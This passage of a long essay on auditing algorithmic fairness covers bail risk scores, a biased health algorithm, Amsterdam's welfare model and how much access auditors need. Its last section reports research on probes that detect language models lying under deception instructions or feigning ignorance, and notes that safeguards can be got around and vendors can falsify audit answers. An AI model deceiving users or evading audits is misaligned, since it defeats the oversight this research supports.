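As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues turn to science and technology studies, a field that examines how people and technologies shape each other. They borrow the sociologist John Law's idea of *heterogeneous engineering*, which means planning for the human and technical parts of a system together. Mobile phone designers know that a phone is useless without a network, a charger and a company to provide the service. Likewise, the designer of a bail tool should find out how judges use scores before promising any effect on releases.

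### The other four traps

Programmers like code they can reuse. In machine learning, the same method can predict reoffending, loan defaults or bad hires, and some researchers have built a fairness "wrapper" meant to fit around almost any model. The *portability trap* is to assume that a tool that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. Even two courts may have different concerns. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich found a similar problem with French light bulbs and generators in West Africa, which failed partly because their designers hadn't considered how villages would share a generator or pay for the power. Akrich called such built-in expectations about users *scripts*. Selbst and colleagues want developers to write their scripts down, which developers can partly do in the intended-use section of a model card.

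The *formalism trap* is to treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" uses COMPAS as an example, because mathematics couldn't settle the dispute over whether it was fair. The paper's remedy draws on Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how people settle on one version of a new technology. Different groups want the technology to solve different problems, and the version with powerful backers often wins even if it isn't the best. Sometimes people redefine the problem as one they can already solve. Developers do this when they define fairness as something a computer can calculate and then announce that their product has it. Designers should therefore ask whose problem a definition solves, and listen to people such as defendants, who usually have little say.

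A new tool can also change the people around it, and overlooking this is the *ripple effect trap*. Courts punish people for several reasons, including deterrence and rehabilitation, but a risk score measures only how likely someone is to offend again. Judges who see the score every day may start to give that reason more weight. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies and planning for some well-known patterns:

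- **People use new technology in old power struggles.** When two similar hospitals got CT scanners, radiologists and technicians fought over who could run the machines and interpret the results.
- **People adapt to being measured.** The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a defendant's friends had been arrested, and defendants could easily learn to lie.
- **New people take over.** A county might adopt a tool to reduce its jail population, then elect officials who use it to keep people locked up.

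*Making a Murderer*, a philosophy paper, describes how a risk score could help cause the crime it predicts. A high score can lead to a harsher sentence, which can make the person more likely to commit another crime. The tool then looks accurate, and a check against past records may not reveal that it contributed to the outcome.

Finally, the *solutionism trap* is overlooking the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default, without scoring anyone. Avoiding this trap requires being willing not to build the tool. The authors therefore suggest checking the five traps in reverse order, because there is little point in perfecting a tool's frame if the tool shouldn't be built.

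In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that using machine learning to predict individuals' futures, and basing decisions on those predictions, tends to fail by its own standards. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, objects to predictive punishment even when it is accurate and fair between groups, because it violates a person's right to be treated as an individual.

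### What a formula loses

Selbst and colleagues name three features of fairness that formulas leave out. First, fairness is *procedural*, meaning it depends on how and why someone made a decision. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for theft does not, although she loses her job either way. Most fairness metrics compare only outcomes. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, two philosophers, add that a just procedure must treat similar cases alike. They argue that in a society with deep injustices, algorithms alone are too crude to identify which cases are similar.

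This point is correct for error rates and impact ratios, but not for all measurements. A paired test, which changes only the name on an application, gives evidence about why a tool scored someone as it did.

Fairness also depends on social context. Employers distinguish between people all the time, and you have to know a particular society to say which distinctions are wrong. American law treats race differently from disability, and schools differently from employers. Auditors can use a metric to compare any two groups, but they need to understand the social context to decide which comparisons matter.

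Last, fairness is *contestable*. People disagree about it, and legislatures and courts change the rules. A developer who writes one definition into software picks a side without any public debate. For example, if the EEOC drops the four-fifths rule as planned, tools tuned to a ratio of 0.8 will still follow it. On the other hand, a written threshold is easier to find and challenge than a recruiter's private sense of what is fair, and a vendor can change it quickly. Putting a definition in code seems to hide the choice mainly when the vendor keeps the code secret. The paper suggests making models that people can interpret and giving defence lawyers a formal chance to dispute a score before the judge.

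### Checking what a number measures

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give auditors a more practical argument in *Measurement and Fairness*. Many systems are meant to measure what social scientists call *constructs*, which nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk. Developers have to infer these from things they can observe, such as test scores or arrests. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many unfair results come from a mismatch between the construct and the data used to infer it.

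Social scientists have long had ways to look for such mismatches, such as checking *reliability*, meaning whether a system gives similar answers when nothing relevant has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up a person's wages over one month, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could seem to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. The developers could have found this fault by moving the start of the period and checking whether the answer changed.

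Auditors check a system's *validity* by testing whether it measures what it is supposed to. Some American health programmes offered extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and used the cost of their care to estimate need. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. An auditor could discover this problem by comparing predicted costs with patients' actual health, which the model didn't use.

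Comparing one tool with another is less reliable, because both may share the same fault. COMPAS, for example, would probably agree with other tools that count arrests as crimes. Jacobs and Wallach also want auditors to consider the consequences of using a measurement. When schools judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, some teachers taught to the test.

Fairness is a construct, and people have disagreed about it for millennia. According to Jacobs and Wallach, the seemingly statistical dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe was really about values. Putting it in mathematical terms made it harder for defendants to take part. Jacobs and Wallach still want to measure fairness, provided that whoever measures it states which meaning they are using. An auditor could already apply this method, although validity is a matter of degree and the method doesn't specify how much is enough.

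### Changing what the decision does

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) argues that even a tool that never made a mistake could be unjust. Suppose a tool predicted perfectly who would be arrested again, at the rates in the Broward County data. It would flag about 510 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 390 of every 1,000 white defendants. With no false positives or false negatives, it would meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's definitions of fairness. But using it would send many more Black defendants than white defendants to jail. Green argues that past and present discrimination created the conditions behind the difference in risk, so the tool would punish people for having suffered those conditions.

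Green calls the usual approach *formal* because it is limited to the moment of decision. His alternative, *substantive* algorithmic fairness, has three steps. The first is to ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he accepts the ordinary metrics.

The second step is to look for reforms before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing can reduce crime and narrow the difference in risk beforehand. Afterwards, a county can make a high score less harmful, for example by offering support instead of detention. Several places have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

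No one asks whether an algorithm would help until the third step. The algorithm might do a different job from the one first proposed, such as finding people whose criminal records the state can clear.

Green also uses this argument to answer defenders of metrics, who say that formulas make hard choices explicit. He says formulas make only two choices explicit, release and detention, and make the others harder to notice. The mathematics doesn't change, but the conflict would disappear if the groups had equal base rates, and it would matter less if a high score didn't lead to jail.

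Better housing would come too late for a judge who has a defendant in court tomorrow. Green concedes that he offers no precise roadmap and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust. He considers this flexibility a strength because reformers can choose whatever is achievable locally. That is reasonable advice for a legislature, but it is less useful to an auditor, who has to reach a finding about one system. Any auditor can still ask what happens to people who get a bad score.

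### Judging a model before anyone uses it

Some philosophers, including Lazar and Stone (2023) in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model can be unjust by itself, whatever anyone later does with it. Lazar and Stone consider a model unjust if its developers could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones.

Exam-monitoring software, for instance, may work worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed around light skin. Suppose that retraining would cut its error rate for those students from 20% to 8% and raise the rate for everyone else from 2% to 3%. By this test, a developer who doesn't retrain it has done something wrong even if no university has yet accused a student of cheating. The test also fits the gender classifiers Buolamwini and Gebru audited, which seem open to criticism regardless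 of how customers used them.

Lazar and Stone have two main reasons for judging predictions separately from decisions. First, justifying decisions by predictions could otherwise be circular. A judge can't justify a detention by pointing to a prediction if the prediction is acceptable only because of the decisions it leads to. Second, they worry about engineers adjusting predictions to bring about their own idea of a just society, which bypasses the people who have the authority to decide.

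This is a good objection to the strictest version of the abstraction error. Most of the practical advice still holds, because Lazar and Stone need to know which groups a society disadvantages before they can apply their test. They also agree that the justice of outcomes and procedures matters more.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument about fairness in which the philosopher Brian Hedden uses coins. In a version with invented numbers, 100 people in one room each hold a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In another room, 50 people hold coins that land heads 90% of the time, and 50 hold coins that land heads 10% of the time. A program is given the exact odds of every coin and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely.

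In the first room, the program predicts heads for everyone, so it is wrong about all of the roughly 40 people whose coins land tails. In the second, about 50 people's coins land tails, and it is wrong about only five of them. The false positive rates are 100% and 10%, yet the program hardly seems unfair to anyone. Hedden concludes that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness.

The coin example also seems to show an algorithm that is fair by itself. Lazar and Stone reply that it leaves out everything that makes real cases unjust, because nothing is at stake and the people in the two rooms have no history of being mistreated. According to the reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an algorithm can sometimes fail these criteria and still be fair, but some of the criteria may be necessary for widely used systems.

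Part of this disagreement is about terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* treats whether a complaint is called one of "fairness" or "justice" as less important than the complaint itself. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, proposes one standard for predictions and another for how people use them to decide who gets what. Selbst and colleagues could probably accept this, as long as nobody presented the standard for predictions as the whole of fairness.

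### Putting people into the model

Defenders of formal methods can respond to the framing trap by adding the judge to the model. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) do this for a decision-maker with mistaken beliefs and get a surprising result.

A recruiter might believe that men with a certain background average 75 on a skills test and similar women average 65, when the true averages are 71 and 69. A tool that ignores sex would report 70 for everyone. This matches her overall expectation, so she would have no reason to revise her belief about the difference. A tool that takes sex into account would report 71 for men and 69 for women. If she gave it as much weight as her own opinion, her estimates would become 73 and 67.

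| | Gap if the tool decides by itself | Gap if the recruiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool ignores sex | 0 points | 10 points |
| Tool uses sex | 2 points | 6 points |

By itself, the tool that ignores sex looks fairer. Once the recruiter is involved, it leaves a larger gap, because it never corrects her.

Gillis and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants saw the average maths score of similar test-takers and estimated how well each test-taker had done. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower on average, although women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for each sex, the gap in ratings disappeared. These results are preliminary and come from one task. Participants seemed mostly to misjudge how the link between education and maths scores differed between men and women, rather than to rate women lower than men with matching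 profiles.

So formal models of fairness can include more of the social context, and the larger models can reveal things that are otherwise hard to see. However, the researchers had to assume how the decision-maker forms beliefs, and that assumption may not hold for a real judge who is tired, stubborn or up for election. Selbst and colleagues expect larger models to fail when a situation is too complex to model or when people still disagree about what fairness means.

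It can also produce awkward advice. In the bail example, a developer who knew how often the judges overruled the tool could make it recommend release for 720 people in group 2. The judges would overrule a quarter of these recommendations, which would leave 540 releases in each group. But the tool would then use a different standard for each group, which could be illegal, and judges who noticed might overrule it more often. Lazar and Stone also don't want engineers to make this kind of adjustment on their own authority.

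### Where an auditor can stop

An auditor who includes the judge in the system under audit could also include the police, the housing market and the history of the county. Selbst and colleagues admit that nobody can design for everything. They suggest drawing the system's boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation, a legal requirement or something a person might do.

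This rule sets a minimum for what an audit must include but gives no stopping point. An auditor who includes the judge finds the gap of 90 releases. But if some of those releases require bail, poorer defendants may stay in jail anyway, and the auditor will miss this unless the audit also includes money. An auditor under pressure could also meet the minimum by picking the most harmless social element.

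De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, make the search more orderly. They accept that all complex organisations need abstraction, and they divide the sociotechnical frame into three parts:

- **Operational:** the people who use the tool and how they control it.
- **Organisational:** management, training and complaints.
- **Institutional:** laws, standards and unwritten norms.

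They tried this on a Dutch public employment service's call for bids to build a system matching jobseekers with work, and found a problem at every level in the system's requirements documents. The documents required no measure of how well the system performed, and therefore no comparison between groups. It was unclear whether caseworkers could see why the system had suggested a match. Jobseekers had no way to complain through the system, and the documents covered privacy law but not discrimination law.

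Nobody had built the system yet, so these omissions hadn't harmed anyone, and the service may have had a complaints office that the documents didn't mention. Still, the review shows that auditors can assess context with a fairly short list of questions. A defender of metrics would also have objected to the first omission.

An audit can sensibly stop at the decision that somebody claims is fair. If a vendor claims only that its tool's recommendations are equal, an auditor can check the tool and state that the finding covers nothing else. If a county claims that its releases are fair, the auditor also has to examine the judges and the bail they set. Selbst and colleagues suggest something similar when they ask designers to identify the exact decision that a fairness standard covers. This makes the choice of claim very important, and companies will prefer narrow ones.

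### Context as an excuse

A vendor could exploit this argument by saying that fairness belongs to the employer's hiring process and sending every complaint to the employer, much as Workday does in its defence against Mobley. Selbst and colleagues don't intend this. They want developers to examine all five traps and publish what they find as limitations of their work. But they set no threshold or penalty, so a company could publish a thoughtful discussion of context without changing anything.

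Green thinks companies gain more from the formal approach, because it lets them call a product fair without giving up anything important. But companies can exploit either kind of standard, since they can meet a narrow one with little effort and a vague one just by talking about fairness.

The solution is probably to give each party its own duty. Another paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute separates the role of building a prediction from that of using it to make decisions, and Lazar and Stone hold those who design and deploy models particularly responsible for how well the models work for disadvantaged groups. In the bail example, the vendor would have to publish the numbers of recommendations (600 and 600), and the court the numbers of releases (540 and 450). Anyone could then see that the gap arose after the tool made its recommendations, and ask the judges to explain it.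 A company that says fairness depends on context should likewise have to say which part of the context it means and who controls it.

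## Does a fair score stay fair once people use it?

Whether a model can be fair by itself is partly a factual question. Auditors could investigate it by measuring the fairness of many models and of the decisions people make with them. If the first measurement predicted the second, auditors could test only the model, which is much cheaper. Otherwise, they would also have to audit the court, hospital or welfare office that uses it. A handful of studies, mostly in American bail courts, have examined what happens once people use a model's scores.

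### Bail judges in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. A 2011 law required judges to consider the score and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could still overrule the default.

In the following months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson cited in The Intercept (2020). But judges gradually returned to their old habits, and more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016. The effect on releases from jail was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool.

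The evidence on race is mixed. Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends in different parts of the state. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions and found that judges were more likely to overrule the default for Black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white ones. Judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones, according to Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices*. This is an example of the framing trap, because testing the score alone could not detect it.

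Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, later separated the effect of the score from the effect of the advice that came with it. Between 2011 and 2013, Kentucky's judges saw the same kind of prediction throughout but got an explicit recommendation only in some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that the advice protects judges, who can blame the tool if someone released on its recommendation commits a crime. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and also found that they used scores strategically.

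The score's error rates are the same with or without a recommendation next to it, so an auditor who reported only those rates would miss that the recommendation changed borderline decisions by about a third.

### One score in two states

Kentucky's law changed several things at once, so it's hard to isolate the effect of the score. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and two tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA scores the risk that an arrested person will miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested for violence. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

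The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed preliminary data on 1,891 people. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how many people the judge did not require to post cash bail.

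| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74.8% (705 of 943) | 74.4% (705 of 948) |
| White | 76.6% (380 of 496) | 75.0% (380 of 507) |
| Non-white | 72.7% (325 of 447) | 73.7% (325 of 441) |
| Women | 79.1% (155 of 196) | 83.8% (171 of 204) |
| Men | 73.6% (550 of 747) | 71.8% (534 of 744) |

Overall, the score made almost no difference, but the gap between women and men grew from 5.5 points to 12, even though the score doesn't use sex. When Imai and colleagues compared men and women at the same level of risk, they also found that the score may widen this gap.

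The trial showed no discernible effect on racial differences, but this is weak evidence that there wasn't one. By a standard calculation, a trial of this size would reliably detect a change in the racial gap only if it were about 11 points or more.

The score didn't make the judge more accurate either. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the same data and found that the judge disagreed with the recommendation in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 25% after seeing it, but the extra agreement didn't reduce mistakes.

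If the judge had followed the recommendation every time, more people would have faced cash bail when they would have stayed out of trouble without it, and the increase would have been especially large among non-white people. The researchers could only estimate a range for the increase, because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done otherwise. Still, the judge seems to have made the outcome fairer than the score alone would have.

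Utah's judges were harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial covering 9,855 people in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges ordered it about 20% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% if they could. So the PSA did change decisions in Utah, making them more lenient.

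Even the score's accuracy by race varies by county. In Pennington County, South Dakota, it predicted missed court dates and new arrests better for white people than for Native American people, according to Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025). Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, an organisation that publishes guidance on the PSA, reports that a study of Fulton County, Georgia, found no evidence that the score made racial bias worse.

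Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. If so, the fairness of a bail score matters less than its critics and defenders tend to assume, because judges often ignore the score.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Jacobs and Wallach give the example of American software that chose patients for an extra-care programme by predicting the cost of their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied this software at a large hospital, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

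The software passed a calibration check on cost, because Black and white patients with the same score later had about the same medical bills. It failed the same check on health. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for the software to select them automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

Both results can be true. Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 a year per condition on white patients but only $2,000 on Black patients, who have less access to care. It then spends $10,000 on a white patient with four conditions and the same amount on a Black patient with five. Software that predicted costs perfectly would give them the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker. An auditor who checked only how well the software predicted costs would find nothing wrong.

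The researchers then trained versions with different targets. When the target was the number of active chronic conditions instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. They also worked with the manufacturer on data from about 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had almost 49,000 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%.

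Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the software's choices. They did so only slightly, and much less than giving the software a better target would have. This is the strongest case here for fixing the model, but the researchers used past records to calculate whom the new versions would have selected. They didn't test whether the changes made anyone healthier.

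### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to find such faults before using a model on anyone. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city gave journalists its code, documents and test results, but to protect privacy, city staff ran the journalists' tests on the personal data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the technical findings. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains the story that Lighthouse wrote with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

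The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose workings staff could follow, assessed its effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted the firm Deloitte. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, an employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

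The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some of the inputs. The council still opposed the project. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, but the city went ahead.

The first version's results differed by nationality.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
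|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, and to non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third row as its standard because a pointless investigation can be distressing, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. By this measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

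The city corrected this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had needed investigation counted for less if the applicant was non-Western and for more if the applicant was Western. The city did the opposite for cases that hadn't needed investigation. The gap almost disappeared, but the gap in the second row grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

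In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding real problems. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

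The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. It may have been partly due to chance, since there were fairly few wrong flags in each group among the 1,600 applications. The summer's applicants may also have differed from the earlier ones.

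People often cite Smart Check to argue that nobody can engineer fairness. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting one bias could leave others, such as bias against migrant women. But the city discovered the failure by applying its own fairness metric to real applications. This seems to be a reason to keep measuring after launch, even if earlier results were good. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), Hilde Weerts makes the related point that people can establish discrimination only after it has happened.

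The city went back to its caseworkers, who had themselves disproportionately flagged women and Dutch nationals by mistake. A month before the pilot ended, the city's executive had agreed in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023) that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use. The entry still lists more equal treatment as an advantage, based on tests from before the pilot.

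### Advice from language models

Judges often ignored the PSA, but people may treat a language model's advice differently. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one race, participants favoured that race too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed the advice even when they thought it was poor.

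In this experiment, a test of the model would have predicted quite well how unfair the decisions were. But the participants weren't actually hiring anyone, and a recruiter who has to work with the new employee might be more careful.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, the same facts the PSA uses and asked it to decide the Dane County cases. Llama 3 would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. But it is now an old model, and because no judge saw its answers, the result doesn't show how judges would respond to such advice. Neither study followed recruiters or caseworkers who used a language model's advice to make decisions about real people, which is evidence an auditor of such a system would need.

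### What a decisive trial would look like

An auditor probably has to look further beyond the model when people overrule it more often. Bail judges overruled their tools very often, and in different directions in different places, so the score's fairness was a poor guide to the fairness of the decisions. At the hospital, doctors corrected little, and the choice of what to predict mattered more. An auditor can count how often people overrule a tool for each group before deciding how much of the institution to examine. Amsterdam's experience suggests that the auditor should also repeat the model tests on new cases.

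These studies can't settle the general question, because none of them compared outcomes for real people when some decision-makers had a biased score and others had a corrected one. A trial could do this by randomly assigning cases to have no score, the original score, or a score corrected to meet a stated fairness metric. Audits of models would be enough for that kind of use if the correction narrowed the gap between groups in final decisions about as much as it did in the model's output, but not if the gap in decisions hardly changed.

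The trial would need several courts or offices, because Dane County's results would have misled officials in Utah. It would have to last for years, because the effect in Kentucky faded. If the two groups were the same size and decisions split roughly evenly, researchers would also need about 12,500 cases, more than the whole Utah trial had, for each pair of conditions they compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in the gap between the groups.

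Researchers would also have to know which decisions were right. In a welfare trial, they would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applications, which would mean troubling some people who had done nothing wrong. Otherwise they would learn about errors only among the people the model had flagged.

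## How much access does an auditor need?

A company's own auditors usually see more of its systems than outsiders do, but they are less independent. Outside auditors can often work without the company's help if they need only the system's answers, but if they need to examine the model's inner workings, the company can choose who audits it unless a law limits that choice.

### From black-box to white-box access

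Suppose an outsider wants to audit a résumé-screening tool. *Black-box access* lets the auditor submit résumés and see which ones the tool advances. *Grey-box access* also lets the auditor see some intermediate results, such as the raw score before the tool applies a cutoff or, in a language model, the probability of each word.

*White-box access* lets an auditor examine the model's inner workings. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. An auditor who can read the *hidden layers*, which are the layers between the input and the output, can look for signs of how the model reached its answer. With the *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training, an auditor can also run the model independently or retrain it.

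Auditors can learn some things only from documents, logs and conversations with staff. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call access to these sources *outside-the-box access*. It differs in kind from access to the model. Someone with all the tool's weights might not know where employers set the cutoff, which a single interview could reveal.

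Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only a model's answers must find faults largely by trial and error. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small change to an input would alter the answer most, and so attack the model much more effectively. Briefly retraining the model may reveal a dangerous ability that its safeguards only hide. Documents help the auditor decide what to test. They accept that sharing this access creates security risks, and discuss technical, physical and legal ways to limit them. They also want auditors to state what access they had. Audit cards would record this, and Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels take it into account.

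*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks for the company. The paper also says the test results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but that is true only if the company gives auditors the same system and the same answers as everyone else.

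Companies resist giving more access mainly to protect trade secrets, personal data and security. These worries have some basis, since people with only black-box access have used ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train cheaper imitations and get around its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of the company's computing power and training are commercially sensitive. But these are better reasons to control who sees the material than to withhold it from everyone.

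### What each kind of access adds

Until recently, this argument involved few numbers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits with different resources to test whether an auditor who lacked one resource could make up for it with another. For the auditor, they used a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how much data it had from querying the model, and the probe's size, which stood for computing power.

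**Estimating a fairness gap.** The researchers defined the gap as the difference between two groups' average predictions. It would be 0.18 for the invented hiring tool that advanced 60% of group A and 42% of group B. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, deliberately making some fairer than others. The probe estimated each classifier's gap using 4 to 100 queries, half for each group.

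With larger probes, using more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Enlarging the probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and giving the probe access to more of the model's workings cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

An auditor can estimate the gap between two groups' shares of yes answers just by querying the model, because the gap depends only on the model's answers. With two queries per group, the estimate can only be 0, 50 or 100 points, but with 50 queries per group, it can change in steps of two points. Gender Shades, which needed only portraits and answers, shows how far an auditor can get this way.

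A vendor could falsify the answers an auditor receives. If its tool rejected an older woman's résumé, for example, the vendor could send back the tool's answer to a similar résumé that it advanced. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found a very similar input on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They then tested whether the probe could detect if a given answer belonged to the query.

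They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "advance" looks the same for every résumé. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the probe's result by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. More queries helped only up to about 100 per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped.

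So a black-box auditor may have no defence against a vendor that cheats in this way. White-box access isn't a complete defence, because a vendor could falsify the hidden layers too. That would be harder, since several layers would have to stay consistent over many queries.

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four existing language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models had to say whether a statement was true, and in some conversations they had instructions to deceive the user. An answer counted as a lie if a model got the statement wrong with those instructions but right without them. The probe's input included the question and the answer but not the instructions.

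The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The table shows the average scores, and a transcript in it means one question and its answer. The 0.73 is calculated from the reported gain of about 0.17.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

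Thirty times as much data therefore made up for most of the missing access, but not all of it. The scores behind these averages also differed widely between models. With only the text of the answers, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access based on tests of Gemma could be badly wrong for Mistral.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. In one kind, a model pretends not to know the answer when a user says they want to do harm. In another, it claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one kind of lie. Extra data often made these scores slightly worse, and extra access sometimes did too. The researchers suspect that the probes learned to spot signs that a model had been told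 to lie, which would be missing when it lies for another reason. Real auditors rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for, so the lower scores seem more realistic.

### What this means for a fairness audit

The fairness result is easy to overgeneralize because it comes from tiny artificial classifiers with five inputs each, and from one metric. An auditor could not learn who was qualified from more queries or from hidden layers, so the result provides little evidence about error rates. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they knew, and no working auditor has a comparable set. Some of the reported gains also come from comparing the best of 64 attempts. However, a different method might outperform these probes with the same access.

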